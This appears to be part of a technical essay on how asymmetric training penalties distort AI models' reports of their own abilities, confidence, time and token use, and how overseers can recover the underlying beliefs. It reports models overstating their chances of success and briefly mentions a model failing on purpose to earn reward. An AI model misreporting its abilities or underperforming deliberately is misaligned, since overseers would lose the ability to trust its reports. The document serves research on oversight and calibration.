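The trainer must also decide what makes a "yes" correct. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering a question, whether to solve it themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. To label each question, the researchers sampled five answers from the model before training it. A maths question counted as solvable if any of the five was right. A multiple-choice science question needed at least three right answers, because lucky guesses are more common there. The reward was 1 for a decision that matched the label and −1 for one that didn't.

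With these symmetric rewards, the best report is the more likely label. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This exceeds one half when p is above 1 − 2^(−1/5), or about 13%.

| A question counts as solvable if the model gets | "I can solve it" is the best report when p is above |
|---|---|
| at least 1 of 32 attempts right | 2% |
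| at least 1 of 5 right | 13% |
| at least 2 of 5 right | 31% |
| at least 3 of 5 right | 50% |
| all 5 right | 87% |

Yang and colleagues note that a maths problem the model has a 20% chance of solving in one attempt is labelled solvable about 67% of the time. A model that learned this label perfectly would therefore report that it can solve problems it gets wrong four times out of five. For systems that use only one answer, they also tried a reward based on the expected result of a single attempt and the cost of delegating.

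The 13% threshold assumes that the model knows p and that its attempts are independent. A model might instead believe that it has a 20% chance of knowing the right method, which would work every time, and no chance of succeeding without it. Its chance of at least one success in five attempts is then only 20%, so it should delegate. With this kind of uncertainty, the threshold is 50% for every rule in the table.

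What a model "can" do can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, had models attempt each of 100 command-line tasks 32 times. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on 42% of single attempts but solved 85% of the tasks at least once. For the larger GLM-5.2, the figures were 73% and 92%.

In Yang and colleagues' maths experiments, however, models trained on labels requiring one, three or five right answers did about equally well when all were judged against single attempts. This may be because the models solved most questions either nearly always or nearly never, so few questions fell between the thresholds.

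The untrained models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, all chose to solve more maths questions than they got right in one attempt. This doesn't by itself prove overconfidence, because a calibrated model with a 60% chance on every question should choose to solve them all if it treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and it would then get 40% wrong. A programming test gives stronger evidence. Two untrained Qwen3 models delegated at most two of its 722 problems but solved only 8% and 17% of the hardest ones, so they either overestimated their chances or applied a very low threshold for attempting a problem.

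### Training that changes the ability being reported

Yang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some supervised models learned to output only the label, while others learned to write reasoning first, from examples written by the original model or a larger teacher. After training, the researchers sampled five new answers per question from each model to measure its current ability, then judged its decisions against that measure.

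The table shows averages across the six models. The self-assessment score (macro F1) gives equal weight to identifying solvable and unsolvable questions, and a perfect score is 1. The last two columns compare accuracy in answering the questions with accuracy before training.

| Training | Self-assessment, maths | Self-assessment, science | Accuracy kept, maths | Accuracy kept, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
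| None | 0.58 | 0.48 | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised, label only | 0.48 | 0.39 | 34% | 20% |
| Supervised, own reasoning | 0.71 | 0.61 | 88% | 88% |
| Supervised, teacher's reasoning | 0.71 | 0.62 | 91% | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.82 | 0.64 | 101% | 102% |

Training on bare labels destroyed most of the ability the models were supposed to assess. Over three passes through the science data, Qwen3-4B's decisions increasingly matched the original labels, which reflected its ability before training. Meanwhile, its accuracy collapsed and its decisions matched its current ability less well. One advantage of fixed labels is that a model can't earn reward by failing on purpose to make "delegate" correct.

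The supervised runs in the table used ten times the learning rate of the reinforcement learning runs, which could explain some of the damage. In a follow-up on two Qwen3 models, the researchers tried lower learning rates and several other ways of protecting the models' abilities. The best supervised scores on maths were 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning, so the damage doesn't explain the whole difference.

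A model can claim about the right number of questions but be wrong about which ones. After training on the teacher's reasoning, Qwen3-4B claimed 82.4% of the maths questions and could solve 81.8%, but 21% of its decisions were wrong. After reinforcement learning, about 12% were wrong. On the programming problems, the decisions correlated with the model's own success rate even after the researchers controlled for an unrelated model's success rate, so they reflected more than general difficulty.

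The reinforcement learning used standard GRPO, which causes no problem when the rewards are symmetric. But all the sampled decisions on a question are scored against the same label, so a group contains at most two distinct rewards. Group normalisation would therefore cancel a ninefold penalty for overclaiming, and the model would still learn to report the likelier label.

### Stated chances of success

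When asked for a probability of success instead of a yes or no, models usually give one that is too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They then asked a second agent built on the same model how likely each solution was to be correct. Suvarna and colleagues asked for the probability before the attempt.

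The last column of the table shows the weight on successes that would turn the true success rate into the predicted one. The calculation assumes that the model has the same belief about every task and that its prediction is the best report under a weighted proper score, where the reported odds of success are the believed odds multiplied by the weight.

| Model | Succeeded | Predicted | Implied weight |
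|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, software | 22% | 77% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, software | 27% | 61% | 4 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, software | 35% | 73% | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, command line | 42% | 80% | 5.5 |
| Tmax-9B, command line | 55% | 77% | 2.7 |
| GLM-5.2, command line | 73% | 86% | 2.3 |

Undoing these weights would correct the average estimate, but an overseer still couldn't learn much from the estimates about which software tasks had failed. A successful solution received a higher estimate than a failed one 58% of the time for GPT, 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini, where 50% is random. This poor discrimination doesn't explain the overconfidence, because a model that couldn't tell the tasks apart could still give its overall success rate as every estimate, which for Gemini would be 22%.

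Asking the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful solutions and 12 on failures, so the prompt mostly lowered them regardless of whether the solution worked. Claude's fell by 8 and 16 points, which suggests that it found some real bugs, although the difference could be due to chance. Estimates made during the work did not distinguish failures any better. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell slightly more on tasks where Claude eventually succeeded.

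Some of the overconfidence might arise because the model is estimating its chance of solving a task at least once in many attempts, rather than in a single attempt. Qwen3.5-9B's average prediction of 80% on the command-line tasks is far above its single-attempt success rate but below the 85% of tasks it solved at least once in 32 attempts. On a harder set of tasks, however, it predicted about 63% and solved 56% at least once in 32 attempts. On one of those tasks, it predicted 88% and failed all 32 times.

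A model's decisions can help show whether it acts on the probabilities it states. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Before each decision, the models saw the results of any earlier contracts they had accepted.

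Every model overestimated its chances of success, and its choices were approximately rational given its stated estimates. This is evidence that the models act on these inflated estimates rather than on more accurate ones they don't report. But the researchers asked for the estimate and the decision together, so a model may have made its decision fit the estimate it had given.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, which raised its profits. Its stated chances of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion. A model that declines a contract after stating a 70% chance of success is acting as if losing $1 matters more than 2.3 times as much as gaining $1. Alternatively, experience may have lowered the belief it acts on to below 50% while its stated number stayed high. The choices alone don't distinguish the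 two explanations.

### Reading estimates of time and tokens

A model's estimate of a quantity such as time or tokens may summarize an accurate belief. If the model's belief is correct, the table shows what an overseer would see over many independent jobs like the 10-hour task.

| Statistic reported | Jobs that exceed the estimate | Geometric mean of estimate ÷ outcome | Sum of estimates ÷ actual total |
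|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84% | 0.37 | 22% |
| Median | 50% | 1.0 | 61% |
| Mean | 31% | 1.65 | 100% |
| 90% quantile | 10% | 3.6 | 218% |

A model that reports medians therefore looks unbiased to an overseer who counts how often its estimates are too low, but optimistic to one who compares only the estimated and actual totals.

Token use has this kind of skew. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems. A few problems used far more tokens than the rest, and total token use on a single problem could differ by up to 30 times between runs. Before starting, the models systematically underestimated the tokens they would use, and the correlation between estimates and actual use was at most 0.39. A model that reported its median estimate for each problem would also underestimate the total somewhat, so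 underestimation alone doesn't show that the models' beliefs were wrong.

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models for ranges instead, in four settings that included a puzzle game and a simulated warehouse. At each step of a recorded run, the model either gave a lower and upper limit for the resources it still needed or declared the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the true amount was more often above the range than below it. The share of ranges that contained the true amount varied from 0% to 50%.

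Narrow ranges alone are weak evidence of poor beliefs. Lin and colleagues' score is zero if the range misses the outcome. Otherwise, it is 1 minus the ratio of the range's width to the outcome, with a minimum of zero. For the 10-hour task, the best range under this score runs from about 8 to 13 hours and contains the outcome only 19% of the time. But outcomes would fall above and below that range about equally often, so the score doesn't explain why the models' ranges were usually too low.

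Time estimates tend to err in the other direction. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave models 68 short tasks, most of which took seconds. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. In six longer tasks with tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of five to ten. Two small open models underestimated instead, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with the actual times.

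Newer models give better estimates. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the agents on those tasks in separate runs. The prompt didn't mention the consequences of errors or ask for a particular statistic.

| Agent | Forecasts too high | Geometric mean of forecast ÷ runtime | Median runtime | Penalty ratio if the forecasts were quantiles |
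|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3 | 6 minutes | 4.9:1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 10 minutes | 1.9:1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 13 minutes | 1.7:1 |

The last column gives the ratio of the penalty for underestimating to the penalty for overestimating that would make a calibrated model's forecasts too high this often. Sol's forecasts, for example, would be 83% quantiles.

### A learned quantile or plain ignorance?

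Sol's overestimates have some features of a learned quantile. Its estimates are roughly three times too high for both short and long tasks, which would happen if Sol reported a high quantile and its uncertainty was proportional to the length of the task. But a model that underestimated its speed by a factor of three would make the same error.

Other details favour the second explanation. All three agents had the same median forecast, 15 minutes, although their median runtimes ranged from 6 to 13 minutes. The fastest agent overestimated most, which suggests that the agents share an estimate of how long such tasks take and adjust it little for their own speed. Lopsided penalties could produce the same pattern only if they happened to penalise underestimates most harshly for the fastest agent.

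Garikaparthi's results are also consistent with the models not knowing how long they take. GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave times that would be reasonable for a person. They could have learned such times from text, but a model has no direct way to observe its own speed. Garikaparthi also asked which of two tasks would take longer, using 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 chose correctly in only two. The sample is small, and the pairs were designed so that judging by apparent difficulty would give the wrong answer. Still, a penalty on numerical estimates would not explain why GPT-5 got the order wrong when it gave no such estimate.

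A general habit of guessing high or low can't easily explain why models err in opposite directions on time and tokens. Separate penalties could in principle produce these errors, but missing knowledge is a simpler explanation. Time estimates based on human experience would be too long for a fast model, and human experience gives little guidance about tokens. Bai and colleagues found that most of an agent's cost comes from input, because the agent feeds the whole conversation back into the model at every round. They also found that models predict their input less well than their output.

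A decision threshold set by unequal penalties more plausibly explains why models warn of failure late. In Lin and colleagues' tests, models still called more than 70% of runs that would fail feasible after using 60% of the budget. A model with calibrated beliefs would do this if it treated a false alarm as much worse than wasted tokens. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% of the tokens in failed runs with Claude Opus 4.7 and 64% with GPT-5.2. In successful runs, Opus wrongly called success impossible at 2.2% of steps and GPT-5.2 at 6.6%, so part of the difference in savings may come from GPT-5.2 predicting failure more readily rather than recognising it earlier.

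## How can an overseer work back from a biased report to the belief?

If a model trained with nine-to-one penalties reports 36.0 hours, and training reached the best report, an overseer who knows the penalties can infer only that the model gives the task a 90% chance of taking 36.0 hours or less. The lognormal belief for the 10-hour task fits this, but so does a lognormal belief with a median of 20 hours and a mean of 22, or one with a median and mean of about 30. The 10% chance of more than 36 hours means the mean must be at least 3.6 hours, but it could be arbitrarily large.

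Yes-or-no events are easier because the belief is a single number. If the overseer knows the weight in a log or squared score, she can use the formula given earlier to recover that number from one report.

### Two reports and an assumed shape

Suppose that a copy of the model, trained with equal penalties, reports 10 hours for the same task. If both copies hold the same belief, the overseer now has its median and its 90% quantile. If she also assumes that the belief is lognormal, two numbers are enough to determine all of it. The 90% quantile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so

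standard deviation on the log scale = log(36.0/10)/1.28 = 1.0

mean = 10 × exp(1.0²/2) = 16.5 hours.

The overseer's answer depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and some statistics are more sensitive to that assumption than others. The table compares the lognormal belief with a Weibull distribution that also matches the two reports. Engineers often use Weibull distributions to model the time until a part fails.

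| Statistic (hours) | Lognormal | Weibull |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 75% quantile | 19.6 | 21.0 |
| 90% quantile | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 99% quantile | 102 | 75 |
| Mean | 16.5 | 15.2 |

The two shapes have similar means but different 99% quantiles. A third report, under three-to-one penalties, would barely help the overseer choose between them, because their predictions for it differ by only 1.4 hours. A report under 99-to-one penalties would separate them better if the model had learned such a high quantile accurately, which takes a lot of data.

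Small failures of training also affect the overseer's estimate. If training left the model reporting 30 hours, where the expected penalty is already close to its minimum, the overseer would calculate a standard deviation of 0.86 on the log scale and a mean of 14.4 hours.

A model can also give several quantiles in one answer. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models forecast the training loss of other language models, giving a median and an 80% interval. In one example, all eight true values fell inside the intervals. This is weak evidence about calibration, since perfectly calibrated intervals would contain all eight values 17% of the time if the values were independent, and values from a single training run are unlikely to be.

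### Estimating an unknown quantile level

An overseer who doesn't know the penalties can estimate the quantile level from outcomes. If 150 of 200 tasks finish within the reported time, the estimate is 150/200 = 0.75. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/200) = 0.03 if the tasks are independent. Under a lopsided linear penalty, a level of 0.75 means that underestimates are penalized three times as heavily as overestimates. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 2.2 to 4.3. At higher levels the ratio is harder to estimate. If 180 of the 200 tasks finished in time, the estimated ratio would be 9, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 16.

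This count assumes that every report is a quantile at the same level. Suppose that, of the 200 tasks, 60 of the 100 with low estimates finish in time and 90 of the 100 with high estimates do. The overall share is still 75%, but if the level were the same for both groups, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

Economists call a fact that they use for such a check an instrument. It must be something the forecaster knew when making the forecast, such as the type of job, the previous outcome or the forecast itself. If the report X is the quantile at level τ given everything the forecaster knew, then every instrument W satisfies

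E[W × (1{Y ≤ X} − τ)] = 0,

where 1{Y ≤ X} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the report and 0 otherwise. Setting W = 1 for every task gives the simple count. With more instruments than unknown parameters, no value of τ will usually make all the averages exactly zero in a finite sample. The estimator, known as the generalised method of moments, picks the τ that brings them closest to zero, giving more weight to the averages that the data measure more precisely. If they remain too far from zero, the overseer rejects the assumption that the reports are quantiles at one level that make full use of the instruments.

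*Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) applies this approach to a family of penalties that includes both the lopsided linear penalty and squared errors weighted differently by direction. For squared errors, the estimator compares the total size of the overestimates and underestimates rather than the number of each. If a model's overestimates add up to 900 hours and its underestimates to 300, the simple estimate is that underestimates were penalized three times as heavily.

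They studied 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters who had each predicted US output growth in at least 20 quarters. The survey doesn't tell participants which statistic to report. For 90 of them, growth was on average higher than predicted. A standard test that assumes squared error rejected rational forecasting for close to 30% of the participants. When the researchers allowed squared errors from overprediction and underprediction to have different weights, the rejection rate fell to about 5%, the rate expected by chance at their significance level. The estimates implied that most forecasters minded overpredicting growth more than underpredicting it, and the asymmetry needed to explain their forecasts was modest.

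This doesn't establish that the forecasters were rational. Elliott and colleagues warn that their test has little power with so few forecasts per person. With 20 outcomes, the estimated quantile level has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so a forecaster who reports 40% quantiles would often pass as one who reports medians. They also prove that the standard test can err in the other direction and miss a forecaster's misuse of information when that misuse cancels the effect of her lopsided penalty.

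### Levels that vary with the forecast

A forecaster may report a high quantile in some circumstances and a low one in others. Schmidt and colleagues extend the estimator to such cases by letting the level depend on a "state variable" s that the forecaster knew:

τ(s) = Φ(θ₀ + θ₁s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which keeps the level between 0 and 1. They recommend using the forecast itself as the state variable by default. If θ₁ is zero, the level is constant.

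They also recommend including the forecast among the instruments. In one simulation, the true level rose and fell in waves, while the test assumed it changed steadily in one direction. With 250 forecasts, the test detected the mistake 96% of the time when the forecast was an instrument. When an older outcome replaced the forecast, the rate fell to 9%, no better than the test's false alarm rate.

Schmidt and colleagues applied the method to the US Federal Reserve's forecasts of economic growth for 176 quarters between 1969 and 2012. Forecasts made at the end of the previous quarter were consistent with a constant quantile level of 59%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Forecasts made in the middle of the previous quarter gave some evidence against a constant level (p = 0.07), and a level that rose with predicted growth fitted them well.

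The second application covers 2,192 daily forecasts of rainfall in London by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Because many days are dry, the researchers estimated expectiles, which work better than quantiles when the probability of exactly zero is large. They could clearly reject a constant level. The table gives the levels that the fitted formulas imply.

| Growth forecast | Quantile level | Rain forecast | Expectile level |
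|---|---|---|---|
| −3% | 33% | 1 mm | 42% |
| 0% | 46% | 5 mm | 55% |
| 3% | 59% | 10 mm | 70% |
| 6% | 71% | 20 mm | 91% |

Both sets of forecasts therefore seem to exaggerate when they predict something extreme, although the evidence for low growth forecasts is weak. At 20 mm, the rainfall forecasts look like the best reports under a squared-error penalty that is ten times as large for underestimates. This doesn't mean that anyone chose such a penalty. The experts who tune the weather model may fear criticism for missing a storm, or they may want the model to produce heavy rain as often as it really falls. Forecasts at a constant level can't match that frequency, because they vary less than the weather.

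The Federal Reserve's pattern has several possible explanations too. The staff may dislike different errors in booms and recessions, or they may overreact to new information. They may also underestimate how strongly policy pushes growth back towards its long-run trend. The last two explanations involve mistaken beliefs and no lopsided penalty.

The best report can fall at different quantile levels even when the penalty is fixed. In the two earlier jobs, for example, both beliefs had a mean of 100 hours, but the best reports under the exponential LINEX penalty were the 55% quantile of one and the 77% quantile of the other. An overseer who saw only these levels might conclude that the penalty had changed between the jobs.

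### What reports and outcomes cannot identify

Even an overseer who estimates the quantile level perfectly can't tell from it what scale the penalty used to measure errors. For example, a penalty might be the absolute difference between the estimated and actual hours after each is raised to a power k. All penalties of this form elicit the median, but they treat individual errors differently. If a job takes 10 hours, an estimate of 15 is penalized 2.7 times as much as an estimate of 5 when k is 3, but only two thirds as much when k is 0.25.

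Lieli and colleagues used this family to revisit the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of the French budget deficit from 1980 to 2000. The estimated quantile level fell from 0.46 to 0.33 as k rose from 0.25 to 3, each with a standard error of 0.11, so none of the estimates differed significantly from the median. But the forecasts fit some penalties that are heavier for overestimates and others that are heavier for underestimates. Earlier work had concluded from such estimates that, for some countries, forecasters treated underestimates of the deficit as up to three times as bad as overestimates. Lieli and colleagues reply that this follows only if the penalty depends on the size of the error alone, an assumption that researchers seldom defend.

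Asking for more quantiles doesn't solve this problem. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) relies on a result that penalties for a list of quantiles are sums of penalties for the individual quantiles. Each of those penalties can use its own scale.

If an evaluator knows the belief behind every report, she can recover almost any penalty, apart from its overall size, given enough variety in the beliefs and permitted answers. Lieli and colleagues show that the rare exceptions include penalties that elicit the mean or a quantile. Restricting the permitted answers helps with the penalties for the mean, but not with those for quantiles.

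In one of their examples, a forecaster faces an exponential Bregman penalty with a parameter a. If she may report any probability, she reports her true belief whatever the value of a. If she may answer only 0 or 1, she answers 1 when her belief exceeds

1/(1 − exp(−a)) − 1/a.

This threshold is 72% for a = 3 and 28% for a = −3, so her restricted answers reveal the parameter. An overseer could restrict a model's answers in the same way, but this works only if the model recalculates the best answer under its penalty. A model that only learned to state probabilities may apply some other threshold when it has to say yes or no.

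#### Quantile or expectile?

Two different statistics can also produce the same reports. If every belief is a bell curve, a three-to-one linear penalty and a 5.5-to-one squared penalty both give the mean plus 0.67 standard deviations. An overseer couldn't tell from the reports which penalty the trainer used, however many jobs they covered. The same problem arises with any set of beliefs that differ only in location and scale, meaning that each is a shifted and stretched copy of the others.

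An overseer can tell which of the two statistics a model reports by comparing tasks for which its beliefs have different shapes. For the 10-hour task, the 75% quantile is 19.6 hours, and a squared penalty weighted about 1.6 to one leads to the same report. For the predictable task, the 75% quantile is 11.4 hours, but the same squared penalty leads to a report of 10.6 hours.

The ambiguity is sometimes harmless. According to Schmidt and colleagues, Patton and Timmermann proved that if beliefs vary in mean and variance but keep the same shape, lopsided penalties from a broad class lead to reporting a quantile at a fixed level. The overseer can then use the estimated level without knowing the penalty, but this requires assuming more about the data.

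#### Lopsided penalty or mistaken belief?

The overseer's hardest problem is telling a lopsided report from a mistaken belief, because outcomes alone can't separate them. Suppose one model has a calibrated belief about the 10-hour task and reports its 75% quantile, 19.6 hours. A second, pessimistic model believes the median is 19.6 hours and reports that median. If the same happens on every task, the two models give identical reports, and 75% of tasks finish within the reported time either way. More data would make the overseer more certain of the 75%, but wouldn't show which kind of model gave the reports.

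Schmidt, Katzfuss and Gneiting (2020) show in their Supplementary Material that if outcomes are continuous, any report within the range of possible outcomes is a quantile of the correct distribution at some level, whether or not the forecaster was rational. In one of their examples, a forecaster honestly reports the mean of her belief but has misjudged how strongly today's value depends on yesterday's, so her reports look like quantiles whose level varies with recent events.

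Suppose a model exaggerates the differences between jobs, reporting 130 hours when the evidence supports a mean of 120, and 70 hours when the evidence supports 80. If actual times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 hours, the actual time falls below the report 69% of the time for the long jobs and 31% of the time for the short ones. The growth and rainfall forecasts show the same pattern, but here it comes entirely from the model's belief.

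Reports can also look lopsided because the overseer has information that the model lacked. If she knows that a supplier is running late but the model didn't have that information, the model's honest median is a low quantile given what she knows. She should therefore use only instruments that were available to the model when it made its report.

### Correcting reports with past outcomes

Recalibration avoids the question of what caused the bias. The overseer collects past reports and outcomes, works out what usually happened after each report, and adjusts new reports accordingly. A simple version fits a straight line,

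outcome = β₀ + β₁ × report + error,

and replaces each new report with the fitted value. Economists have used this regression since 1969 to test forecasts. If the reports are accurate means, β₀ is 0 and β₁ is 1.

Suppose a model's reports are 90% quantiles, and its beliefs are all lognormal with the same spread as the belief for the 10-hour task. If the beliefs are calibrated, outcomes average 46% of the report, and the median outcome is 28% of it. An overseer can therefore multiply a report by 0.46 to get the mean of the belief, or by 0.28 to get the median. She can learn both numbers from the reports and outcomes of past jobs, without knowing the penalty.

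The corrected number still doesn't establish what the model believes. The calibrated model and the pessimistic one both reported 19.6 hours, and recalibration gives a median of 10 hours for both, which matches only the calibrated model's belief. This may not matter to a manager who only wants to plan the work, but an overseer can't use the corrected number to learn whether the model understands the risks.

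Recalibration also can't restore distinctions that the report has lost. In the earlier example of 1,000 software changes, it would replace the 300 reports of a 100% chance of an outage with 20%. That is right on average, but the model's belief was 12% for most of those changes and 60% for the others. Under nine-to-one penalties, a forecast of 138.4 hours could come from a job with a mean of 100 hours and a standard deviation of 30, or from one with a mean of 132 and a standard deviation of 5. If the two kinds of job are equally common, recalibration gives 116 hours for both. Fitting a separate correction for each kind would help if the overseer could tell them apart.

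A correction that works on past jobs can fail when the jobs change. An overseer who has learned to divide reports by 3.6 gets the right median for the 10-hour task. The predictable task has the same median but a 90% quantile of 12.9 hours, so the same correction gives 3.6 hours instead of 10. Past outcomes may also be unrepresentative, for example if managers approved only the jobs with low estimates.

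The correction also fails if the penalty changes or is applied to a different number. If the developer retrains the model with equal penalties, it will report 10 hours for the 10-hour task, and the old correction will turn that into 2.8. If training continues with the nine-to-one penalty but scores the corrected number, the best report becomes 130 hours, which the correction turns back into 36. The overseer therefore needs to keep her correction out of the training loop or refit it after each round of training.

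### What an overseer can ask a model

An overseer can ask a model about the same job many times, in separate conversations, with different instructions and information, whereas the economists who studied the Federal Reserve's forecasts could not ask the staff for a different quantile.

An overseer can name the statistic she wants. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for predicting the result of a machine learning experiment. It specifies the median for that single run, rather than a best-case result, a confidence score, an expected utility or an average over repeated runs. This wording makes the request unambiguous, though the model may not follow it.

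She can also vary how much evidence the model gets. In the example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the model had an average error of 0.045 when given the full description of the training run and 0.58 when given only the early part of the loss curve. If a model also gives a wider interval when it has less information, its reports probably reflect its uncertainty, because a fixed margin would leave the width unchanged.

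The table shows how further questions could distinguish three models that all report 19.6 hours for the 10-hour task. The first has a calibrated belief and usually reports its 75% quantile, but reports a different statistic when instructed to. The second has the same belief but reports its 75% quantile whatever statistic the overseer requests. The third is pessimistic, with a median of 19.6 hours and the same spread on the log scale, and reports the statistic the overseer requests.

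| | Calibrated, follows instructions | Calibrated, fixed habit | Pessimistic, follows instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual report | 19.6 hours | 19.6 hours | 19.6 hours |
| Similar tasks that finish in time | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Report when asked for the median | 10.0 hours | 19.6 hours | 19.6 hours |
| Report when asked for the 90% quantile | 36.0 hours | 19.6 hours | 70.7 hours |
| Stated chance of more than 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 75% |

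Asking for the 90% quantile distinguishes the second model from the third, whereas asking for the median doesn't. The last row assumes the models state their probabilities honestly, but training may have biased those too. If reinforcement learning has narrowed the spread of the model's answers, varying the question is more useful than repeating it.

An overseer with access to the training records may also know the reward, which helps her distinguish the effect of a lopsided penalty from pessimism when outcomes alone can't. Suppose the records show a three-to-one penalty and 75% of tasks finish within the reported time. She would expect that share if the model's beliefs were calibrated. A model with the pessimistic belief would have learned to report 38.5 hours under that penalty, and 91% of tasks would finish in time. If the records instead show equal penalties, a 75% share suggests that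 the model is pessimistic.

This inference fails if training did not teach the model to give the report that scores best under the written reward. For example, if group normalisation cancelled a nine-to-one penalty, a model with calibrated beliefs could report medians. An overseer who relied on the written reward would expect 90% of tasks to finish in time, see only 50% do so, and wrongly conclude that the model was too optimistic. To guard against this, she can run the same training program on artificial tasks whose true distribution she knows and check which quantile the model learns to report.

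## How can training keep beliefs calibrated when some errors cost more?

The previous section's corrections are for a model that has already learned a lopsided report. A developer who can still choose the training may not need them. She can score the model's stated probabilities with a proper scoring rule, so that the model does best by reporting its true belief, and design the reward without considering that some errors are worse than others. A person or a simple program can account for that difference later, when turning the belief into a decision.

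### One probability for every threshold

In the earlier example of 1,000 software changes, a model gave 700 of them a 2% chance of causing an outage, 250 a 12% chance and 50 a 60% chance. A nine-to-one linear penalty led it to report 0% for the first group and 100% for the rest. Under the Brier score, it would report the original probabilities, and each team could apply its own threshold for delaying a change: 10% for a team that minds a missed outage nine times as much as a needless delay, and 50% for a team that minds both equally.

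The table shows the expected total cost of each team's decisions, counting a needless delay as 1.

| Reports | Missed outage costs 9 | Missed outage costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, 12% and 60% | 366 | 64 |
| 0% and 100%, from nine-to-one training | 366 | 254 |
| 7.4% for every change | 666 | 74 |

The nine-to-one reports suit the first team perfectly, but the second would do better ignoring them and releasing every change, for a total loss of 74. The reports in the last row are also calibrated, because 74 of the 1,000 changes cause outages, but they are much less informative. A proper score rewards both calibration and informativeness, so the average Brier penalty is lower for the first row (0.052) than for the last (0.069).

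### When one predictor can serve many penalties

In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) asked whether a developer can train a predictor before knowing which penalty will apply. The true probability of each event would work for every penalty, but in general it can't be learned from data, so they set a lower standard. An omnipredictor gives reports that a simple formula can convert into decisions. For every penalty in some family, those decisions do almost as well as the best rule in a chosen comparison class. The class might contain all rules based on a weighted sum of a change's size and its author's experience.

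Calibration isn't enough to meet this standard. Suppose half of the changes reported at 12% touch the database and cause outages 20% of the time, while the other half cause them 4% of the time. The reports are calibrated, but a team with a 10% threshold would do better with a rule that released the second half. The 2021 theorem rules this out by requiring multicalibration, which means that among cases with the same report, the outcome must be nearly uncorrelated with every rule in the class. The theorem covers penalties that are convex in the decision and change at a limited rate. Gopalan and colleagues show that multicalibration isn't always enough for non-convex penalties, or for doing about as well as yes-or-no rules made by applying cutoffs to the rules in the class.

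*From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that also covers non-convex penalties. It requires calibration and "multiaccuracy", which means that the prediction errors are uncorrelated with a set of tests derived from the penalties and the comparison rules. The proof uses a simulated world in which each event happens with exactly the reported probability, so acting on the reports is the best policy there. Calibration ensures that this policy has the same average penalty in the real world as in the simulation, and multiaccuracy ensures the same for each comparison rule. Therefore, no comparison rule can have a lower average penalty than this policy in the real world.

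Forecasting a quantity for use under different penalties takes more than one number. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2024) describes a retailer who sells an item for $1 and buys it at a wholesale price that changes daily. When the wholesale price is 10 cents, the best amount to stock is the 90% quantile of demand, and when it is 50 cents, the best amount is the median. A forecaster who doesn't know tomorrow's price could report the whole distribution of demand, but a shorter list of statistics may be enough. To choose decisions within ε of the lowest expected penalty, about 1/ε statistics suffice for any penalty that changes at a limited rate. If the penalties are also convex, about 1/ε^(2/3) suffice, ignoring logarithmic factors. Needing fewer statistics matters because the running time of the paper's learning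 method grows exponentially with their number.

A developer can also repair an existing predictor with isotonic regression, which replaces its reports with observed frequencies and averages neighbouring groups wherever the frequencies fall as the reports rise. If events reported at 20%, 30% and 40% happen 10%, 35% and 25% of the time, and the groups are equally large, the corrected reports are 10%, 30% and 30%. The method minimises squared error among all corrections that preserve the order of the reports, and *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) describes it as an omnipredictor.

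A single predictor can't be guaranteed to work well for every penalty. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) studies forecasters who predict events one at a time and learn as they go. It gives guarantees for an infinite family of proper scores, but proves that no such guarantee is possible for all bounded proper scores at once. None of these theorems shows that reinforcement learning makes a language model multicalibrated, so we need experiments to find out how well the design works for language models.

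### Training a model to state its confidence

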